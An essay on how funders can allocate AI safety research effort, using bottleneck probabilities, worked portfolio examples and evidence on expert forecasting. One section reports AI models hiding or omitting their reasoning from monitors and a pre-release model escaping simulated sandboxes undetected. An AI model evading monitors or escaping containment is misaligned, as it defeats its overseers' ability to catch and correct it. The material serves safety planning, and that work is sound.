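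Human judgement may be the next bottleneck in safety research. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that even if AI handled every task with a numerical score, people would still have to decide which scores matter and whether a technique will keep working on more capable models. *Automation collapse* similarly argues that if people check automated research by testing the results, they will still have to do the work of establishing that a system is safe.

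Handing that work to AI carries its own risk. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even without attempting sabotage, because many alignment tasks are hard for people to supervise. A component that AI finishes early may only appear to be ready. A funder that expects AI to speed up measurable research should therefore put more of its own money into judgement and checking.

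### The dispute over spreading bets

People have long argued that AI safety should pursue a variety of approaches. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) pointed out that nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, so different teams should start from different assumptions. Some could run experiments on the assumption that future systems would resemble current ones, while others could look for principles that would apply to any design. She considered a line of work worthwhile if it helped cover the range of reasonable assumptions. She defended the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's controversial theoretical research because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions.

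One objection to spreading researchers across approaches is that it borrows a principle from finance that does not apply. Investors spread their money because they dislike risk and will accept a lower average return to reduce it. A safety funder who wants to prevent a catastrophe should choose whatever reduces its probability most. If one approach offers the largest reduction per extra researcher, everybody should work on it, however risky that seems.

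The objection is right about the goal, but a funder with that goal may still have good reason to spread effort. In the earlier examples with approaches that may never work, only the chance of success mattered, and the best plan was still to start with the approach more likely to work and add the other if the first had not worked.

This reason does not apply if the second approach can work only when the first does, so it matters a lot whether the two share failure modes. The other reasons for spreading effort do not depend on risk aversion either. A funder may need several components, may learn from a small project whether a large one is worthwhile, or may find that researchers are far more productive in their own specialities.

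The objection does show that neglect alone is not a good enough reason to fund an approach. The assumption behind an approach can be reasonable and neglected but still too unlikely to justify adding another researcher. Effort can also be spread too thinly, since a researcher working alone in a field may achieve little. If approaches reduce risk only once they are fully developed, a small budget may achieve the most when spent on one.

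### Components that improve by degrees

In the models, a component is either ready or not, but many safety techniques improve gradually. A monitor might catch half of an AI's harmful actions this year and 90% in three years, so there is no single date on which it becomes ready.

When components improve gradually, work on the stronger ones still has some value. Suppose three safeguards are all necessary and work independently with probabilities of 50%, 80% and 90%, so the chance that all three work is 36%. Raising the weakest by one percentage point adds 0.72 points to that chance. Raising the strongest by the same amount adds 0.40 points, whereas under a strict weakest-link rule it would add nothing.

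A planner can bring such a component back into the earlier models by dividing it into stages, each with its own arrival time. For example, a monitor might first be good enough for limited use of a system and later for full use. Suppose limited use provides 30% of the full benefit. The monitor has a 10% chance of being the last thing that limited use is waiting for, and a 50% chance of being the last thing that full use is waiting for. If extra work brings both stages forward by a month, its expected value is

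0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.38 months of the full benefit

A planner who counted only the second stage would put the value at 0.5 months.

### Techniques that stop working

The models also assume that a component remains available once it arrives, but some safety techniques become less effective as AI improves. One of the most useful techniques has been reading the reasoning an AI system writes down before it acts. This works only as long as the system needs to write down its reasoning and does so openly.

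AISI's tests suggest that both conditions are weakening. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 interviews with experts to set out how this might happen. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected.

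According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested what models could do when instructed, and has no figures on how often they hide their reasoning in ordinary use.

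Monitoring actions alone is not a complete replacement. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with below 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of the runs, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. Monitors caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

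When a necessary component can expire, its expiry date is a deadline for the others. Suppose reading a model's reasoning will work until year 4, and a safety case also requires a second component whose arrival time is normally distributed with a mean of year 5 and a standard deviation of 2 years. There is a 31% chance that the second component arrives while the first still works. Finishing the second a month earlier or keeping the first useful for another month would raise this chance by about 1.5 percentage points, but finishing the first sooner would not raise it.

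If the two are rival approaches, a funder cannot stop the search when one succeeds, because another has to be ready before the first stops working. How long an approach works depends more on what models can do than on how much time passes, so faster progress in AI capabilities shortens that period. A developer might extend it by avoiding training methods that encourage models to hide their reasoning, and gaining a month this way may cost less than finishing the replacement a month sooner.

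## A worked portfolio and the problem of estimating its probabilities

Many portfolios mix the two cases. Several components are all necessary, but researchers can pursue some of them by more than one approach. A small example shows how to value a speed-up in such a portfolio.

Suppose safety depends on components A, B and C. A takes either 2 or 6 years, and B takes exactly 4. C has two rival approaches: C1 takes 3 or 9 years, and C2 takes 5 or 8. The two durations in each pair are equally likely, and the pairs are independent. C is ready when its faster approach succeeds, and the portfolio is finished when its slowest component is ready:

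F = max(A, B, min(C1, C2))

There are eight equally likely outcomes.

| Outcome | A | B | C1 | C2 | C is ready | Finish date | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | Year 3 | Year 4 | B |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 | Year 3 | Year 4 | B |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 | Year 5 | Year 5 | C2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 8 | Year 8 | Year 8 | C2 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | Year 3 | Year 6 | A |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 8 | Year 3 | Year 6 | A |
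| 7 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 5 | Year 5 | Year 6 | A |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 8 | Year 8 | Year 8 | C2 |

The finish dates add up to 47, so the expected finish is 47/8 = 5.875 years from now.

In a mixed portfolio, a small speed-up to an approach has value only if that approach is the first to deliver its component and that component is the last to arrive. The bottleneck probability is the chance that both happen in the same outcome. Counting the entries in the last column gives a bottleneck probability of 3/8 for A, 1/4 for B, 3/8 for C2 and zero for C1.

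C1 scores zero even though it finishes before C2 half the time. When C1 finishes first, it delivers C in year 3, but B is still unfinished. When C is the last component to arrive, C1 takes nine years and C2 finishes before it. Multiplying C1's chance of finishing first (1/2) by C's chance of arriving last (3/8) would give 3/16, which is wrong because C can't arrive last when C1 is fast.

Average dates are even more misleading here. A and B take 4 years on average, C1 takes 6 and C2 takes 6.5. C1 is the one item where a small speed-up is worthless, but a planner who looked only at these averages would fund it, concluding that C is the slowest component and C1 its faster approach.

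### Spending two years of speed-up

The rule is exact in this example for speed-ups of up to a year. For larger ones, we have to recalculate the eight finish dates.

| Speed-up | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Two years on A | 0.625 years |
| Two years on B | 0.25 years |
| Two years on C1 | 0.25 years |
| Two years on C2 | 0.625 years |
| One year each on C1 and C2 | 0.375 years |
| One year each on A and C2 | 0.75 years |

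The first year saved on A gains 0.375 years and the second gains 0.25, because in outcome 7 A stops being the bottleneck once it takes less than five years. Returns to speeding up a necessary component diminish in this way, and they diminish faster for B, where the second year saved gains nothing because C is never ready before year 3.

C1 has increasing returns, as expected of a rival approach. Saving one year on it gains nothing, but saving a second gains 0.25 years, because C1 then takes seven years instead of nine and finishes before C2 whenever C2 takes eight.

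C2 is also a rival approach, but its second year gains less than its first because A or B becomes the bottleneck once C2 is fast enough. Increasing returns to an approach last only while its component is the bottleneck.

The best plan in whole years is to spend one year each on A and C2, which spreads the effort over two necessary components. Spending one year each on C1 and C2 gains only half as much, because the year on C1 is wasted. With four years to allot, spending two each on A and C2 would gain 1.375 years, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains (1.25 years), because speed-ups of necessary components are complements.

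### What it is worth to know the bottleneck

A funder who has to guess will choose A or C2 and gain, on average, 3/8 of a month for each month of speed-up. Knowing which of the eight outcomes was coming would let the funder always choose the bottleneck and gain the whole month, so that knowledge is worth up to 5/8 of a month for each month of speed-up. A funder with a small budget could therefore spend up to 5/8 of it on finding out the outcome and be no worse off.

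Knowing the outcome in advance is worth even more when the funder has two years to allot. The funder could then tailor the plan to the outcome, gaining 2 years in half of the outcomes and 1.5 in the other half. That averages 1.75 years, compared with 0.75 for the best plan made without knowing the outcome.

Partial knowledge helps too. If the funder learned only how long A would take, the average gain from a month of speed-up would rise from 3/8 to 5/8 of a month. Learning only how long C1 would take would add as much, even though a small speed-up to C1 is worth nothing. If C1 turned out to be fast, the funder would know that money spent on C2 would be wasted. Learning only how long C2 would take would add half as much. So the best item to investigate may not be the best item to speed up, and a cheap pilot study of C1 might be worth funding.

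All this assumes that the funder learns the answer before committing the money, while there is still time to save.

### How to estimate the probabilities

The example gave the probabilities of the eight outcomes, but in practice a funder has to estimate them, starting by listing every component that safety depends on and every approach to each. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* calls for including all the work, because any task can become critical under some circumstances. It permits a condensed list if time is short, but cautions that condensing too much hides the points where several lines of work meet and merge bias arises.

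The next step is to ask people who know the work how long each item might take. The traditional PERT method, as Soukhakian (1988) describes it in *A Generalized Algorithm to Evaluate Project Completion Times and Criticality Indices*, asks for an optimistic duration a, a most likely duration m and a pessimistic duration b, and then sets

average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

standard deviation = (b − a) / 6

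For an approach that might take 2, 4 or 12 years, this gives an average of 5 years and a standard deviation of 1.7 years. But that treats 2 and 12 as close to the limits of what is possible. If the expert meant a 10% chance of taking less than 2 years and a 10% chance of taking more than 12, the standard deviation should be nearer 4 years. It is safer to ask for the dates by which the expert gives a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, and separately for the chance that the approach never works.

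The experts should make these estimates about clearly defined outcomes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Predicting Progress* (2024) describes a pilot with the forecasting platform Metaculus in which reviewers of five life science proposals made forecasts about two research milestones for each proposal. The organisers had defined the milestones with the project leads.

The wording matters as well. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, panelists predicted what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been rapid. The institute first reported their answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the report after readers of *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the survey, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

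The funder then has to separate causes that would move several dates together from those that would move only one. Soukhakian notes that dates may also be linked because many managers shift staff towards whatever is behind schedule. A delay that affects only some of the items can change which one is best to speed up. Suppose A and C1 depend on the same new tool, so both are fast or both are slow. Each item's range of dates is unchanged, but B is now the bottleneck half the time, and A and C2 a quarter of the time each, so B goes from a poor choice to the best one.

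With these estimates, the funder can run the same simulation that project planners use for criticality indices, except that each run first finds the earliest approach within each component and then the latest component. An item's estimated bottleneck probability is the share of runs in which it sets the finish date. For a large speed-up, the simulation should recalculate the finish date in every run, as in the table of two-year gains.

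Finally, the funder should check whether changing the assumptions changes the best choice. If q is the chance that C1 takes three years instead of nine, the bottleneck probabilities are (1 + q)/4 for A, q/2 for B and 3(1 − q)/4 for C2. As q goes from 0 to 1, A's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.5, while C2's falls from 0.75 to zero. A and C2 look equally good at q = 1/2, but A is much safer for a funder who doesn't trust that estimate.

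GAO carried out a full analysis of this kind for a veterans' hospital in Las Vegas. The schedule had 6,098 activities. The project executive identified 22 risks and interviews with 14 experts added 11, and GAO merged and pruned the combined list to 20. The official finish date was 29 August 2011. The simulation gave a less than 1% chance of finishing by 20 October 2011 and a 50% chance of finishing by 1 March 2012. The project finished on 14 December 2011, a date the simulation had given only a 5–10% chance of meeting. The simulation was too pessimistic, but its median date was closer than the official one. It had assumed that nobody would act to reduce the risks, which may explain some of the error.

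### How well experts forecast completion dates

The best direct evidence on how well researchers forecast their own work comes from clinical trials. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked the scientists in charge of newly registered trials for the probability that their own trial would close by its planned date. Across 536 trials, the scientists' average estimate was 72%, but only 13% of the trials closed on time.

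Benjamin and colleagues scored the answers by the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The scientists scored 0.52. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and forecasting 27%, the on-time rate from a larger set of trials, would have scored 0.14. Only 17% of the scientists they invited took part, so the sample may be unusual.

This is the *planning fallacy*. *Backward planning* describes it as underestimating how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks have taken longer.

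If every team were equally optimistic, the error would act like the same delay added to every project and leave the bottleneck probabilities unchanged. It is more worrying that the scientists could hardly tell which trials would be late. When one trial closed on time and another did not, they gave the on-time trial the higher forecast only about 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A funder needs to know which component will slip, and this result suggests that the people running the projects can barely predict it. But Benjamin and colleagues tested forecasts against each trial's own schedule, and a project planned for eight years will usually finish after one planned for two, even if both run late.

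Established engineering projects may be more predictable. GAO's *NASA* (2026) found that only two of 18 major NASA projects in development reported a delay in the past year, totalling two months. But these projects were already building and testing their designs, while most AI safety research is at an earlier stage. A single year also gives little time for delays to appear.

For AI, forecasters have often erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. A 2022 tournament asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters about AI, climate technology and other subjects, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the first 38 questions to be settled. On four AI benchmarks, domain experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 25%, and superforecasters 10%. Both groups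 had overestimated progress in climate technology. The median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

In a recent example from mathematics, experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. Their survey closed in September 2025 and was reported in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). A year later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated solution to one of the problems. Some panelists had given low figures partly because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years before an award, so the forecast reflected those rules as well as expectations about AI. But in November a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. One week earlier, forecasters had still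 expected that proof in 2035, according to a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Some AI forecasts have been fairly accurate. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* estimates that the experts had expected about nine of the milestones for narrow AI tasks to be reached by the time of scoring, and ten had been. Making all the dates later or earlier by a factor of 1.5 would have made the forecasts less accurate.

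Forecasting errors in opposite directions are a bigger problem for a portfolio than errors in the same direction, because they can change the order in which components are finished. If AI finishes measurable work sooner than forecast and people finish the rest later than forecast, the work left to people is more likely to be the bottleneck than the forecast dates suggest.

Averaging forecasts improves accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, the median of all the forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, although it was not clearly more accurate than extending the current trend. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found that the average forecast of the results of 100 research projects was quite informative. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident people were less accurate. These forecasts were about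 what a study would find, not when it would finish, but they suggest that a funder should ask several people and give no extra weight to the most confident one. A funder could also compare the planned and actual dates of its own past grants to get the kind of base rate that was more accurate than the clinical scientists' forecasts.

### Errors that lead to the wrong choice

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that a decision maker who takes even unbiased estimates at face value and chooses the option with the highest one should expect to be disappointed. In their illustration, retold in the entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

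The same thing happens with bottleneck probabilities. Suppose ten components each have a true probability of 10%, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest estimate will average about 18%, so a funder who chooses that component will expect almost twice the gain that the money brings on average.

The blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler correct for this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The simplest version moves each estimate towards the group average, and moves noisier estimates further. Suppose the true probabilities vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points. An estimate of 20% with an error of 5 points should come down to 15%. An estimate of 24% with an error of 10 points should come down to about 13%, so the component with the lower original estimate is the better choice.

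A team that is too optimistic about when it will finish attracts too much money if it is working on one of several rival approaches, because it looks likely to finish first. If it is working on a necessary component, the same optimism attracts too little money, because the team looks unlikely to finish last. If the team working on A put the chance of taking six years at 25% instead of 50%, A's estimated bottleneck probability would fall from 3/8 to 3/16, and the funder would send the money elsewhere.

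A missing component is harder to notice, because the estimated probabilities add up to one without it. Suppose safety also requires an unlisted component D, which takes seven years. D is then the bottleneck in six of the eight outcomes, and C2 in the other two. Saving two years on A, which seemed to gain 0.625 years, then gains nothing. GAO's hospital schedule also omitted a component, the commissioning of the building's systems as a whole, and GAO had to add it before running the simulation. A funder can include an "unlisted" component with a wide range of dates and see how likely it is to be the bottleneck.

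Overlooking an approach causes the opposite error. If a third approach were certain to deliver C in three years, C would never be the bottleneck, and money spent on C2 would be wasted.

It is also easy to treat a necessary component as a substitute. Suppose C1 and C2 are two methods of detecting deception, and it turns out that each catches a kind of deception that the other misses, so both are necessary. The expected finish moves from 5.875 years to 7.875. C1, which had a bottleneck probability of zero, now has the highest:

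| Item | Bottleneck probability if C1 or C2 is enough | Bottleneck probability if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| B | 1/4 | 0 |
| C1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| C2 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

People disagree about which case fits much of AI safety, so a funder may also have to estimate the probability of each. If the probability that both methods are necessary is r, a month saved on C1 is worth r/2 months, while a month saved on C2 is worth 3/8 of a month either way. C1 is the better choice only if r is above 75%. But a funder who wrongly thinks that one method is enough may also close C1 as soon as C2 succeeds, so that the portfolio is never finished.

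### Whether the probabilities are too soft to use

These estimates can go wrong in so many ways that it is reasonable to ask whether anyone should use them. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* doubted that experts are well enough calibrated for their timeline forecasts to be particularly informative, and suggested concentrating on the reasons for their disagreements. Past forecasts don't help much to settle the question. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found few lessons in old long-range forecasts, because many were too vague to judge and hardly any included a confidence level. Running guesses through a simulation can also make them look like measurements.

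The usual reply is that any allocation implies some probabilities. A funder who pays $2 million to save a month on A, when $1 million would save a month on B, is acting as though A is at least twice as likely as B to be the bottleneck. Writing the probabilities down lets other people question that judgement, which the funder is making either way.

This reply is correct, but a funder's choice implies only a range of probabilities, and having to hold some view does not show that a detailed model will improve it. A funder might do as well with a rough ranking.

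As a compromise, a funder who trusts the possible dates but none of the probabilities could divide two years of speed-up equally among A, B and C2. This brings the finish date forward by eight months in all eight outcomes, whatever their probabilities. Spending one year each on A and C2 gains nine months on average if the probabilities are right, but nothing in outcomes 1 and 2. Ignoring the probabilities therefore loses only one month on average. Leaving a component off the list could lose much more. If the list omitted a seven-year component D, the equal division would gain nothing in six of the eight outcomes.
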